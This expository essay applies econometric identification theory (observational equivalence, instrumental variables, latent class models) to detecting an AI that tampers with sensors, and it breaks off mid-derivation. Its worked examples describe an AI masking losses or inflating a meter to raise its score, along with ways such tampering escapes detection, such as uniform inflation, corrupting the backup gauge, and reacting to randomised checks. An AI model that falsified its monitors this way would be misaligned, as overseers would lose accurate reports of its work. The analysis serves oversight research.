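# Observational equivalence and sensor tampering: what econometric identification theory says about telling them apart

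## When an intact sensor and a tampered one give the same readings

People who cannot follow what an AI does in detail tend to judge it by instruments, such as cameras, logs or automatic tests. The AI can then earn a good score by bringing about the result people want, or by tampering with the instruments to show that result. Identification theory, a branch of econometrics that took shape in the 1940s, deals with a more general form of this problem. It studies which facts about a hidden process someone could work out from unlimited data on its visible output.

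*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center, gives the best-known illustration of sensor tampering. It describes a hypothetical building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and of devices that can act on the room. No human can operate those devices well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. Humans rate predicted footage, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks for the actions with the best-rated outcome.

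The diamond affects the ratings only through the camera's picture of it. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal scores well, but so does one that lets a thief swap it for a fake or one that feeds the camera a false image. People can't tell these plans apart by reading them, because the plans are too complicated to follow.

Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, are a good idea, but they don't rely on them because a capable enough planner might defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. They would rather train the AI to answer questions about what it has worked out. Identification theory can settle whether extra sensors help, and which kind, but it needs a more exact version of the story to do so.

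### Vault A and Vault B

Suppose a vault runs for many separate episodes, say one a night, and at the end of each a sensor gives one of two readings, "safe" or "lost". In Vault A the diamond is safe in 90% of episodes and the sensor is intact, so it shows "safe" in exactly those episodes. In Vault B the diamond is safe in only 60%. There the AI has rigged the sensor, and in three quarters of the episodes where the diamond goes missing the reading is "safe" all the same. The share of "safe" readings in Vault B is therefore

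0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9,

which is also the share in Vault A. Over a thousand typical episodes the two vaults compare as follows.

| | Vault A | Vault B |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, reading "safe" | 900 | 600 |
| Diamond lost, reading "safe" | 0 | 300 |
| Diamond lost, reading "lost" | 100 | 100 |
| All "safe" readings | 900 | 900 |

The owner sees 900 "safe" readings and 100 "lost" ones in both vaults. All the "safe" readings in Vault A are true, but a third of those in Vault B are false. The "lost" readings are true in both, which makes the tampering harder to suspect because a sensor that reports a loss one night in ten appears to be working.

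Two simplifications keep the arithmetic simple. First, the episodes are independent and the rates never change, so the order of the readings carries no information. Second, the mask is perfect, so a masked loss produces exactly the reading that a safe diamond would. The second condition is much harder to meet with a real camera, because the false footage has to match genuine footage in every respect that anyone measures. An imperfect mask leaves a trace in the data, which the owner can look for with ordinary statistical methods.

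### Structures, models and what the data can fix

The vocabulary for this situation goes back to *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950). Koopmans and Reiersol start from the point that investigators in many fields want to know the mechanism they suppose lies behind their observations, as well as the distribution of those observations.

A *structure* is one fully specified account of that mechanism. It consists of a probability distribution for everything unobserved, together with relations that determine the observed variables once the unobserved ones have their values. In the vault, the unobserved facts are whether the diamond is safe and whether the mask is working. The relation is that the reading is "safe" if the diamond is safe or the mask is working. Write p for the probability that the diamond is safe, and m for the probability that a loss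 gets masked. Vault A is the structure with p = 0.9 and m = 0, and Vault B is the structure with p = 0.6 and m = 0.75. Each structure implies exactly one rate r of "safe" readings:

r = p + (1 − p) × m.

A *model* is the set of structures one is prepared to consider. Making an assumption means removing structures from that set. An owner with no opinion about tampering would keep every pair of p and m between 0 and 1.

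Two structures are *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same distribution of everything observed, as Vault A and Vault B do. A quantity is *identified* if it has the same value in every structure of the model that fits that distribution. The true safety rate p is not identified, because it is 0.9 in one vault and 0.6 in the other. The rate r of "safe" readings is trivially identified, because it is part of the observed distribution. Delatte (2025) shows in *The Role of Unobservables in Statistics and Econometrics* that identification cannot fail for any question that concerns only the distribution of observable things. It can fail when the question concerns something for which no observations exist.

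Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, surveyed more than two dozen terms that econometricians use for varieties of identification and fitted them into one scheme with three ingredients. The first is whatever would be knowable from unlimited amounts of the kind of data one has. To this one adds what one assumes, which is the model, and then names what one wants to know. That last item is identified if the knowable part and the assumptions together leave it only one possible value. For the vault's owner, the knowable part is r, the assumption is the formula above with its permitted values of p and m, and the object of interest is p. (Lewbel's "structure" is a whole set of specifications where Koopmans and Reiersol mean a single one, a trap for anyone who reads the two side by side.)

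Data can narrow the range of a quantity without identifying it. The *identified set* contains all the values that remain possible given the distribution of the data and the assumptions. In Lewbel's example, if we know only that households spend an average share β of their budgets on food, the average share for clothing must lie between 0 and 1 − β. In the vault, with r at 0.9, p can be anything from 0 to 0.9, because for each of these values a masking rate of (0.9 − p)/(1 − p) would produce the same r. The readings therefore put an upper limit on how safe the diamond is, but no lower limit above 0.

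These limits depend on the assumptions. If the owner knew that the AI could mask at most half of all losses, the set would shrink to the range from 0.8 to 0.9. The formula also assumes that the sensor never reports a loss while the diamond is safe. If false alarms are possible, even the upper limit disappears, because a sensor that ignores the room and shows "safe" nine nights in ten is compatible with any p. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for starting with the data alone and then adding successively stronger assumptions. In the lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) uses the term "Law of Decreasing Credibility" for the principle that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

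Any rate of "safe" readings could come from an intact sensor or from a continuous range of tampering scenarios. The problem therefore doesn't require the AI to mask exactly 75% of the losses, as in Vault B, because the owner does not know beforehand that the sensor should show "safe" in 90% of episodes. Had the AI masked two thirds of the losses, the sensor would have shown "safe" in about 87% of episodes, as would an intact sensor on a vault with an 87% safety rate.

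Koopmans and Reiersol's general rule is that data can test an assumption only if the assumption narrows the range of distributions the model allows. Assuming that the sensor is intact, m = 0, does not narrow that range, because varying p alone can produce any rate from 0 to 1, which is every rate the full model can produce. So no set of readings could be evidence of tampering in this model.

### Why watching longer does not help

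*Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans 1949) divides inference into two steps, from the observations to their distribution and from that distribution to the structure. Identification concerns the second step, and more data help only with the first. The owner's estimate of r has a standard error of 3 percentage points after 100 episodes and 0.3 points after 10,000, but the possible values of p still range from 0 to about 0.9.

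Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, argues that larger samples sharpen the inferences a researcher can already make but do not allow new kinds of inference. Those require either new knowledge about the population or a new sampling process that yields data on different features of it. His later lecture gives an example. Someone sees a person and the person's reflection move together and wonders whether the image causes the person's movements, the movements cause the image, or some outside stimulus drives both. Manski points out that observing more people in front of mirrors, however many, would not answer this, but a little knowledge of optics would.

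The same result has a Bayesian form, which is perhaps the easiest to remember. Bayes' theorem, in the version that Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, set out, makes the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data proportional to its probability beforehand times its likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the data. For two rival hypotheses this becomes

posterior odds of A to B = likelihood ratio of A to B × prior odds of A to B.

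Any record of n episodes with k "safe" readings has probability 0.9^k × 0.1^(n − k) under both Vault A and Vault B, since each reading has the same chances in both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for every possible record, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. An owner who begins by thinking Vault A nineteen times as likely as Vault B will still think so after any number of episodes.

Such an exact match is unusual, as a case of less precise tampering shows. Suppose the AI in a vault with a 60% safety rate masks only half of the losses, so that the sensor shows "safe" in 80% of episodes. If 200 nights bring 180 "safe" readings and 20 "lost" ones, the likelihood ratio in favour of Vault A over this vault is (0.9/0.8)^180 × (0.1/0.2)^20, or about 1,500, so the readings nearly settle which of the two vaults they came from.

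In most textbook problems, the prior matters less as observations accumulate. When Sosa and colleagues estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the posterior variance is 1/(1/τ² + n), where τ² is the variance of the prior and n is the number of observations. As n grows, the 1/τ² term becomes negligible, and people who began with different opinions come to agree. But two owners who disagree about Vault A and Vault B will never come to agree by looking at the readings, because both vaults give the same ones.

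Bayesian methods always give some answer, which can be misleading. Suppose an owner starts out treating all values of p and m between 0 and 1 as equally likely. As readings accumulate with 90% of them "safe", the owner's beliefs about p converge to a fixed distribution between 0 and 0.9, with density proportional to 1/(1 − p) and a mean of about 0.61. The distribution is the same in Vault A, where the true value of p is 0.9, and in Vault B, where it is 0.6, so the mean is close to the true value in Vault B only by coincidence.

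The data have moved the mean from 0.5 and ruled out values above 0.9. Lewbel reports a definition under which this is enough to call p "Bayes identified", because the posterior differs from the prior. This is a weak property, since the shape of the posterior within the identified set still comes entirely from the prior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that in some situations a prior can identify a parameter that standard theory counts as unidentified. The identifying information then has to come from the prior, so the prior must be justified like any other assumption.

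### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

People who call two mechanisms indistinguishable may have any of three questions in mind, and it matters a good deal which.

The question may be whether the *readings* differ, meaning the distribution of the data that the present sensors produce. Vault A and Vault B have the same distribution. The clumsy tamperer's differs from Vault A's, so an observer who collects enough readings can tell them apart.

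They may instead be asking whether *any obtainable data* would differ. For Vault A and Vault B, the answer is now yes. If the owner opens the door on a hundred randomly chosen nights, the diamond will be gone on about 10 of them in Vault A and about 40 in Vault B. This assumes that the AI cannot predict the visits and that the owner can recognise a fake. The AI's internal computations may be another source of data. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor which correctly predicts what a falsified camera will show must in some form represent the falsification, so its computations could differ even when the readings are the same.

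No data can show whether the diamond would have survived last Tuesday if the AI had acted differently, because nobody can observe the same case under two treatments. One can only compare it with other cases and assume that the comparison is fair. Manski gives the same reason when discussing the effects of schooling and criminal sentences.

The third question is whether anyone could compute the difference in reasonable time. Identification theory doesn't address this, because it assumes the investigator knows the distribution exactly and can deduce everything that follows from it. But two distributions can differ even when every known method of telling them apart takes impossibly long, as with the output of a good pseudorandom generator and a series of fair coin tosses. Data from inside an AI could conceivably pose the same problem.

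Confusing these questions leads to mistakes. An owner told that the vaults are "observationally equivalent" might conclude that nothing can be done, even though opening the door is still an option. The owner might also relax on hearing that the AI's internals must contain the answer, without asking whether anybody can read them.

### Equivalent with respect to what?

The statement "p is not identified" is therefore incomplete unless it names the data and the assumptions. Lewbel argues that identification always requires a model, even in a randomised experiment, where researchers routinely assume, for example, that the outcomes of some subjects do not affect others and that dropping out is unrelated to the treatment.

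Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this discipline to the testing of language models. The paper's definitions are relative to an "evaluation regime", a finite protocol that fixes which interactions the evaluator can observe. Two hypotheses about an AI's underlying aims are equivalent under a regime if they imply the same distribution of data within it, though they may differ without limit outside it. A claim that testing cannot verify an AI's aims therefore depends on the regime and on what the AI can do with information about whether it is being tested, so the claim has to be reassessed if the regime changes.

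Identification can depend on assumptions that seem unimportant, such as the shape of a distribution. Koopmans and Reiersol open their paper with two quantities related by a straight line, each measured with error. The errors are normally distributed and independent of the true values. If the true values are also normally distributed, any slope fits the data, so no sample can reveal the right one. If the joint distribution of the measurements is not normal and certain of its higher moments exist, those moments determine the slope exactly. The instruments and the line are the same in both cases. Lewbel remarks that normality, which researchers assume by habit, is the worst possible case for this problem.

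This freedom is easy to abuse. The quickest way to identify p in the vault is to assume that m is zero. The true safety rate then equals the rate of "safe" readings, so the estimate is 90%, and a long run of episodes makes it look extremely precise. Koopmans and Reiersol warned against choosing assumptions this way. They wrote that a model should rest on prior knowledge of the phenomenon and perhaps on simplicity, never on the researcher's wish to have an answer, and they called this a matter of "scientific honesty".

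The warning matters because the data cannot show whether ignoring it was a mistake. Delatte notes that when two accounts fit the observations equally well, the choice between them has to rest on theoretical grounds alone. An owner might have such grounds for setting m to zero if, say, the sensor comes from a good manufacturer and has worked for years in other buildings. This is decent evidence about how often sensors break, but much weaker evidence about a sensor controlled by an AI whose score goes up when the sensor is wrong.

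## Koopmans's undetectable fraud and the outside variable that exposes it

An owner who won't assume that the sensor hasn't been tampered with needs another assumption, preferably one supported by independent reasons. Economists studying markets worked out which assumptions can fill this role. Price and quantity depend on buyers and sellers at once, so a record of prices and quantities doesn't show how either group behaves. According to Lewbel, Philip Wright was apparently the first to notice this, in 1915. In data on pig iron, what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve was really a supply curve traced out by changes in demand. Koopmans explained the difficulty in 1949 by imagining a fraud.

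### The forged equations

The market has one good, with price p and quantity q in each period, and two equations:

demand: q + αp + ε = u

supply: q + γp + η = v

Here α and γ set the slopes, ε and η are constants, and u and v are unobserved shifts in demand and supply that average to zero. Buyers buy less at a higher price, so α is positive, and sellers offer more, so γ is negative.

A prankster who knows the true equations multiplies demand by 2/3 and supply by 1/3, adds them, and publishes the result as the demand equation:

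q + ((2α + γ)/3) p + (2ε + η)/3 = (2u + v)/3.

The prankster then forges a supply equation with weights of 2/5 and 3/5:

q + ((2α + 3γ)/5) p + (2ε + 3η)/5 = (2u + 3v)/5.

Putting in numbers makes it easier to see what has happened. With α = 1, γ = −1, ε = −12 and η = 0, the equations become:

| | True | Forged |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | q = 12 − p + u | q = 8 − p/3 + (2u + v)/3 |
| Supply | q = p + v | q = 4.8 + p/5 + (2u + 3v)/5 |

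In a period without shifts, both pairs of curves cross at a price of 6 and a quantity of 6. If demand shifts by u = 2, both pairs cross at a price of 7 and a quantity of 7. The two pairs cross at the same point for every possible shift, because any prices and quantities that satisfy two equations also satisfy every weighted sum of them. The forged curves slope the right way and have the form the theory prescribes, so Koopmans concludes that no number of observations would reveal the deceit.

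The forged equations predict prices and quantities as well as the true ones do, as long as nothing about the market changes. If the government introduces a tax of 2 per unit, however, sales fall from 6 to 5, while the forged equations predict a fall to only 5.75.

### What rainfall adds

Koopmans next supposes that the good is a crop and that rainfall r during the growing season affects supply:

supply: q + γp + δr + η = v.

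Demand is unchanged. Rainfall is exogenous, meaning it affects the market without the market affecting it, and by assumption it is statistically independent of u and v.

The prankster can still forge the supply equation, since any mixture of the two equations contains q, p and r, just as a supply equation should. But a forged demand equation would also contain r, which the model leaves out of demand. The prankster might try to hide the rainfall term in the unobserved disturbance, but the disturbance would then vary with rainfall, contrary to the model. The assumption that a given variable has no direct effect in a given equation is called an *exclusion restriction*.

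The assumption also provides a way to calculate the slope. Taking the covariance of each term in the demand equation with r removes the constant and u, which leaves

cov(r, q) + α cov(r, p) = 0, so −α = cov(r, q)/cov(r, p).

Suppose supply in the numerical example is q = p + r, where r is rainfall measured from its average. An extra unit of rain then lowers the price by 0.5 and raises the quantity by 0.5. The ratio of the quantity change to the price change is −1, the true slope of demand. Under the forged slope of −1/3, the same fall in price would have raised the quantity by only a sixth of a unit.

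Economists call a variable used in this way an *instrumental variable*, or instrument. In the classical definition, which Biørn (2017) gives in *Identification, Instruments, Omitted Variables, and Rudimentary Models*, an instrument is an observable variable that is correlated with the explanatory variable and uncorrelated with the equation's disturbance. The effect of the explanatory variable is the instrument's covariance with the outcome divided by its covariance with the explanatory variable. Wright applied the method to markets in a 1928 appendix. As Biørn recounts, Reiersøl in 1941 and Geary in 1943 independently arrived at it for variables measured with error, which is closer to the problem of a bad sensor.

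If consumers' income affects demand but not supply, it identifies the supply equation in the same way. Each equation then lacks a variable that the other contains, so no mixture of the two can be mistaken for either. Koopmans treats income as exogenous only for the sake of exposition, and admits that it isn't, because what happens in a market affects people's incomes.

An equation that is not identified as a whole can still have identified parts. In another of Koopmans's examples, demand depends on this year's income and last year's, and supply on neither. Mixing in the supply equation scales both income coefficients by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. The data can therefore determine the relative importance of past and present income, but not how buyers respond to price.

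### Independent disturbances

Further assumptions about u and v could also expose the fraud. If u and v are independent, the two forged disturbances have a positive covariance of (4 var(u) + 3 var(v))/15. An analyst with good reason to believe the true shifts are unrelated would therefore reject the forged pair.

A more careful prankster could avoid this. If u and v have equal variances, the prankster can keep the forged demand equation and make the supply equation with weights of −1 and 2. The new supply equation, q = 3p − 12 plus a disturbance, still slopes upward, and the two forged disturbances are uncorrelated. If the shifts are normally distributed, the forged disturbances are also independent, and the analyst has no remaining test for the forgery.

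The independence of u and v is more useful when combined with rainfall, and Koopmans uses the two together to identify supply without the income variable. Once rainfall has identified demand, the analyst can calculate u. A forged supply equation that gives weight λ to demand has the disturbance λu + (1 − λ)v, which is independent of u only if λ is zero.

### The order and rank conditions

Koopmans worked at the Cowles Commission, an economic research institute whose members generalised these examples. Koopmans and Reiersol adopted their notion of a structure from Leonid Hurwicz's *Generalization of the Concept of Identification* (1950). It covers relations of any shape, not only equations with a few numerical parameters. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, list Hurwicz's paper among the first general formulations of the problem.

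The Cowles researchers proved that if a linear model doesn't restrict which variables enter which equation or how simultaneous disturbances are related, every structure observationally equivalent to the true one consists of linear mixtures of the true equations. To show that an equation is identified, we therefore only need to show that no other mixture fits its description.

Suppose the model has G equations, whose coefficients form a matrix with one row per equation and one column per variable. For equation g, let A_g be the submatrix of columns for the variables that g excludes.

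- *Order condition* (necessary): A_g has at least G − 1 columns. In words, the equation must exclude at least as many variables as there are other equations.
- *Rank condition* (necessary and sufficient, when exclusions are the only restrictions): rank(A_g) = G − 1. In words, the excluded variables must actually appear in the other equations, and in sufficiently different combinations.

The crop market has two equations, so the order condition requires demand to exclude at least one variable, and it excludes rainfall. A_g then contains a zero for demand and δ for supply, and its rank is 1 unless δ is zero. If rain has no effect on the crop, δ is zero. The order condition still holds, because the model permits rainfall in the supply equation, but the prankster can't be detected, because a forged demand equation that mixes in supply would also contain no rainfall.

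Koopmans and Reiersol point out that such exceptions generally take up a negligible part of the range of possible coefficients, so chance would almost never produce one exactly. A tamperer, however, can produce one deliberately. *Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation* (2025) analyses a yes-or-no sensor whose attacker flips some of the ones to zeros and some of the zeros to ones. An attacker who sets the two flip rates to add up to one makes the readings useless, because they then have the same distribution whatever the sensor detects.

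More detailed data does not necessarily satisfy the conditions for identification. Koopmans discusses a simple Keynesian model in which savings equal investment by definition and both depend on this year's and last year's income. With three equations in the model, the savings and investment equations each need to exclude two variables, but each excludes only one. The economist Mordecai Ezekiel had tried to solve this problem by splitting investment into four categories. Koopmans shows that the split did not help by itself. Identification came from variables that affected one category and not the others, such as a cycle peculiar to housing.

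Even the rank condition guarantees uniqueness only within the chosen restrictions. *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* shows that conflicting models can each satisfy their own rank condition and still validly represent the same data.

### An AI that inflates its meter

Suppose that an AI runs a solar plant for part of each day and that its score depends on a meter. Let y be the plant's true output, x the number of hours the AI is in control, and z the amount of sunshine. The AI's control raises output because it aligns the panels well. It also gives the AI time to tamper with the meter, which adds a falsification t to the reading s:

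y = ax + bz + u

t = cx + v

s = y + t = (a + c)x + bz + (u + v).

All variables are measured as deviations from their averages. Hours and sunshine vary separately, and neither is related to the unobserved u or v. A regression of the reading on x and z then gives a + c as the coefficient on x and b as the coefficient on z. If a + c is 5, an extra hour of AI control might add 5 units of power, or 3 units of power and 2 of falsification.

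Now add an old gauge on the outgoing line that the AI cannot reach. The gauge responds to true output, but nobody remembers its scale, so its reading is r = ky + e, where k is unknown and e is an error unrelated to everything else. (Economists use the brightness of night lights as a second gauge of national output in a similar way.) Substituting for y gives coefficients of ka on x and kb on z. Suppose the data yield these numbers:

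| | Effect of an hour of AI control, x | Effect of a unit of sunshine, z |
|---|---|---|
| Meter s | a + c = 5 | b = 2 |
| Gauge r | ka = 1.5 | kb = 1 |

We can calibrate the gauge with sunshine, which adds 2 units to output and 1 to the gauge, so k = 1/2 = 0.5. An hour of AI control moves the gauge by 1.5, so it must add a = 1.5/0.5 = 3 units of real output. The meter shows 5, so the remaining c = 2 units are falsified.

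Without data on sunshine, an honest AI would fit the readings equally well. With a = 5, c = 0 and k = 0.3, an hour of control still moves the meter by 5 and the gauge by 1.5. But a gauge with this scale would rise by only 0.6 for each unit of sunshine, and the observed rise is 1.

The calculation is an instrumental-variable estimate in disguise. Replacing y with (r − e)/k turns the equation for the meter into

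s = (1/k)r + cx + (v − e/k).

An ordinary regression of s on r and x would be biased because r contains the error e. Sunshine can serve as an instrument for r, with x held fixed. The coefficient on x is then the rate of falsification. Biørn works through a case of the same form, in which one explanatory variable needs an instrument and the other can serve as its own.

This identifies how falsification responds to hours of control, but not how much of it occurred on any given day. If u, v and e are unrelated to one another, we can at least find var(v), which measures how much falsification fluctuates for reasons other than x. The covariance between the parts of s and r that x and z do not explain is then k var(u). Suppose this covariance is 2 and the unexplained part of s has a variance of 5. Then var(u) is 4 and var(v) is 1. But an AI acting to keep its score steady would add most when output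 falls short, which would make u and v correlated.

### Where the calculation breaks down

If sunshine has no effect on output, b is zero and both numbers in the right-hand column are zero. The ratio that gives k is then 0/0, so every split of the 5 is possible again. A very small b is almost as bad in practice, because the sampling errors can be larger than the coefficients in that ratio.

Sunshine could also affect the falsification. Suppose t = cx + dz + v, so that the meter's sunshine coefficient of 2 is b + d. The data still supply four numbers, but there are now five unknowns, and solving for the effects of AI control in terms of d gives

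a = 3 − 1.5d and c = 2 + 1.5d.

If the AI pads the readings on dull days, with d = −1, then a is 4.5 and c is 0.5. An owner who assumed d = 0 would overestimate how much of the hourly gain was fake.

The opposite mistake is easier for an AI to exploit. Let the true values be a = 3, b = 2 and k = 0.5 as before, and suppose the AI inflates the meter's readings by two thirds. The meter's coefficients become 5 and 3.33, while the gauge's remain 1.5 and 1. The owner calculates k = 0.3, a = 5 and c = 0, and concludes that the meter has not been tampered with. Nothing in the data contradicts this, because a meter that inflates everything by the same factor looks like an accurate meter beside a gauge with a different scale. The owner can avoid the mistake by calibrating the gauge beforehand. If the owner knows that k is 0.5, the gauge alone gives a and b, and the meter then gives c and d without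 any exclusion restriction.

Even if sunshine does affect falsification, the original data show that c and d cannot both be zero. With an honest meter and a sound gauge, the ratio of control's effect to sunshine's would be the same on both, but it is 2.5 on the meter and 1.5 on the gauge. Comparing the ratios can therefore provide evidence of tampering, but not of honesty.

All of this depends on the AI being unable to tamper with the gauge. Suppose it can, and it adds the same falsification in the gauge's units, so that r = k(y + cx) + e. The gauge's coefficients become 2.5 and 1, and the owner again finds k = 0.5, a = 5 and c = 0.

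*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) makes a similar distinction for sensors that estimate soil carbon. A landowner who earns carbon credits might dry out the soil before the measurement. Drying affects every sensor through one physical event, so it counts as a single unknown, even if the sensors' sensitivity to it differs. Altering each report separately adds one unknown per report, and a single round of reports cannot identify those unknowns without further assumptions. The paper's guarantee does not cover this kind of tampering.

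### What the data can test

The owner can test relevance, the assumption that the instrument affects what it is supposed to affect. If z clearly moves the gauge and the gauge is sound, then z moves output. Scheidegger, Londschien and Bühlmann (2025), in *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models*, mention the usual method, an F-statistic for whether the instruments help predict the explanatory variable.

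Exclusion, by contrast, cannot be tested with the solar plant's four numbers, because they fit perfectly for a whole range of values of d, including zero. Koopmans and Reiersol's rule about testable assumptions implies that when the restrictions on a linear equation are just enough to identify it, the data can test none of them. Checking whether the errors left over from the estimate are correlated with the instrument does not help. As Scheidegger and colleagues explain, when there are only as many instruments as variables that need them, the method sets the estimate so that this correlation is zero, even if the assumption is badly wrong.

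A second instrument allows a partial test. Wind raises solar panels' output by cooling them, so an owner could use it to calculate k again and compare the two values. The Sargan–Hansen J test formalizes this comparison. If the values disagree, something in the model is wrong, but if they agree, both instruments may still be wrong in the same way. An AI that inflates output by two thirds inflates the effects of wind and sunshine alike, so both instruments give k = 0.3. Econometricians have known since the 1980s that the J test can miss errors of this kind.

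A failed test also leaves open which assumption is false. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2026) treats three assumptions as jointly refutable by data: as-good-as-random assignment of the instrument, restrictions on how people respond to it, and exclusion. It also derives inequalities that can help distinguish a failure of exclusion from one of the response restrictions.

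Stronger assumptions allow more tests. Scheidegger and colleagues assume that the average disturbance is zero at every value of the instrument, which is stronger than assuming the two are uncorrelated. They then use machine learning to look for any pattern in the leftover errors that the instrument can predict, and this works even with a single instrument. The test could detect an AI that pads the meter only on the darkest days, because the padding would leave a curved pattern, but it would miss padding that rises in a straight line as sunshine falls.

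Another approach is to test the instrument where it should have no effect. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), a guide for agricultural economists, describes a version that uses only people who did not receive the treatment. If the instrument affects outcomes only through the treatment, it should not predict the outcomes of these people. Heather Sarsons applied this kind of reasoning to rainfall, which many studies of violent conflict had used as an instrument for income. In a working paper that a Harvard blog quotes, Sarsons looked at Indian districts downstream from dams, where income depends much less on rain. Rain shocks still predicted riots there, which suggests that rain affects rioting other than through income.

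The plant's owner could look at days when snow covers the panels. Sunshine then adds little to output, so a meter reading that still rises with it is suspect. But the AI may also detect the snow and stop padding the readings on those days.

Randomising the instrument doesn't settle the matter either. Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, discuss Oregon's 2008 lottery for the right to apply for Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Dividing the lottery's effect on doctor's visits by its effect on coverage gives about one extra outpatient visit in six months for people who enrolled because they won. The random draw makes winners and losers comparable but doesn't guarantee that winning affects visits only through coverage, although that is plausible here. An overseer who randomly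 varies an AI's working conditions has a harder problem, because an AI that notices the variation can change its falsification in response.

Researchers therefore usually defend exclusion by arguing that it is plausible, but such arguments have a poor record. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away* (2025), reviewed 289 studies and found 194 potential violations of the exclusion restriction for weather, the kind of instrument Koopmans had used as an illustration. The studies used weather as an instrument for different variables, and each of those variables is a possible route by which weather could affect the outcomes in the other studies. According to a summary by poliscidata, Mellon found that direct effects of a plausible size would often overturn published results.

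An owner who cannot defend exact exclusion can ask how far it would have to fail before the conclusion changed. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) develops this idea for a continuous range of assumptions, from none to full exclusion. For the solar plant, the formulas above are enough if the gauge is sound. If the owner assumes only that d lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then c lies between 1.25 and 2.75, and c reaches zero only at d = −1.33, where the AI would be adding 1.33 units to the reading for every unit of sunshine lost.

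## What several agreeing sensors can and cannot prove

The owner of the solar plant could measure the falsification only because the AI couldn't reach one gauge. Suppose instead that an owner has several sensors and doesn't know how far to trust any of them. Medical researchers are often in this position, because many diseases have no test that is always right. They have methods for estimating the error rates of imperfect tests from the pattern of agreement alone. These methods depend on an assumption about how the errors are related, which a tamperer can easily violate.

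### Counting the unknowns

A sensor that can only show "safe" or "lost" has two error rates. Write a for the probability that it shows "safe" when the diamond is safe, and b for the probability that it shows "safe" when the diamond is gone. Together with the true safety rate p, that makes three unknowns, but one sensor supplies only one number, its rate of "safe" readings. (The earlier formula for the vault had two unknowns because it ruled out false alarms, which sets a to 1.)

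Two sensors give four possible pairs of readings. The probabilities of the four pairs sum to one, so only three of them are free. There are now five unknowns: p, and an a and a b for each sensor. Even this count relies on *conditional independence*, the assumption that for a given true state the sensors' errors are unrelated to each other. It lets us write the probability that both sensors show "safe" as

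p a₁a₂ + (1 − p) b₁b₂.

Without it, we would need further unknowns to describe how the errors go together.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, made up the shortfall by using a second population. They wanted to compare a new medical test with an older one that also makes mistakes. If researchers give both tests to people from two populations, they get three free probabilities from each, or six in all. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of sick people in each population.

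Hui and Walter tried this on two tests for tuberculosis, with data on 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a study at the Missouri State Sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the older test missed 3.4% of cases and the newer one 3.1%. Researchers at the sanatorium had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. Among these patients, the older test missed 3.0% and the newer one 3.3%, close to the estimates.

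The choice of population plays the same role here as rainfall did in Koopmans's crop market. It affects how common the disease is but, by assumption, has no direct effect on the tests' errors. Someone with one vault in a quiet town and another in a dangerous one could use the same method, provided that the AI masks the same share of losses in both. The populations also need to differ clearly in how common the disease is, because the method can otherwise perform very poorly (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*).

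Even when the number of parameters allows identification, the estimates may be too imprecise to use. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes a latent class analysis of 411 American trials for burglary or car theft in which both the judge and the jury had reported a verdict. The two crimes served as the two populations. The estimated probability that a judge would convict an innocent defendant was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

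A third sensor makes the second population unnecessary. Three sensors can produce eight patterns of readings, which gives seven free probabilities. As Lewis and Torgerson point out, there are also seven unknowns: p and two error rates for each sensor. With a fourth sensor, there are 15 free probabilities and 9 unknowns.

If we drop conditional independence, however, there are more than twice as many unknowns as free probabilities, no matter how many sensors the owner adds. With three sensors, for example, we would need seven numbers to describe the readings when the diamond is safe, seven more for when it is gone, and p, which makes 15 unknowns for 7 free probabilities.

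### Calculating error rates without knowing the truth

Having as many free probabilities as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. *Microeconomic Models with Latent Variables* (Hu, 2016) gives a condition on the sensors. Suppose the true state can take K values, and let M be the matrix whose entry in row i and column k is the probability of reading i when the true state is k. Two distributions of the true state are observationally equivalent exactly when their difference h satisfies Mh = 0. If M has rank K, the only solution is h = 0, so an owner who knows M can work out the distribution of the true state from the readings. For a yes-or-no sensor, the rank is 2 unless a = b, in which case the sensor shows "safe" equally often whether or not the diamond is there.

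The owner usually doesn't know M, but can calculate it from the readings of three conditionally independent sensors. Suppose the diamond is safe in 60% of episodes, as in Vault B, and the AI masks each loss on each of three sensors with probability 0.75, independently across sensors. The first two sensors then give the following pairs of readings.

| First sensor | Second sensor | Share of episodes | Share of episodes in which the third sensor also shows "safe" |
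|---|---|---|---|
| "safe" | "safe" | 0.825 | 0.76875 |
| "safe" | "lost" | 0.075 | 0.05625 |
| "lost" | "safe" | 0.075 | 0.05625 |
| "lost" | "lost" | 0.025 | 0.01875 |

Arrange the four shares in the third column as a 2 × 2 matrix J, with a row for each reading of the first sensor and a column for each reading of the second. Do the same with the last column to get a matrix L. Under conditional independence,

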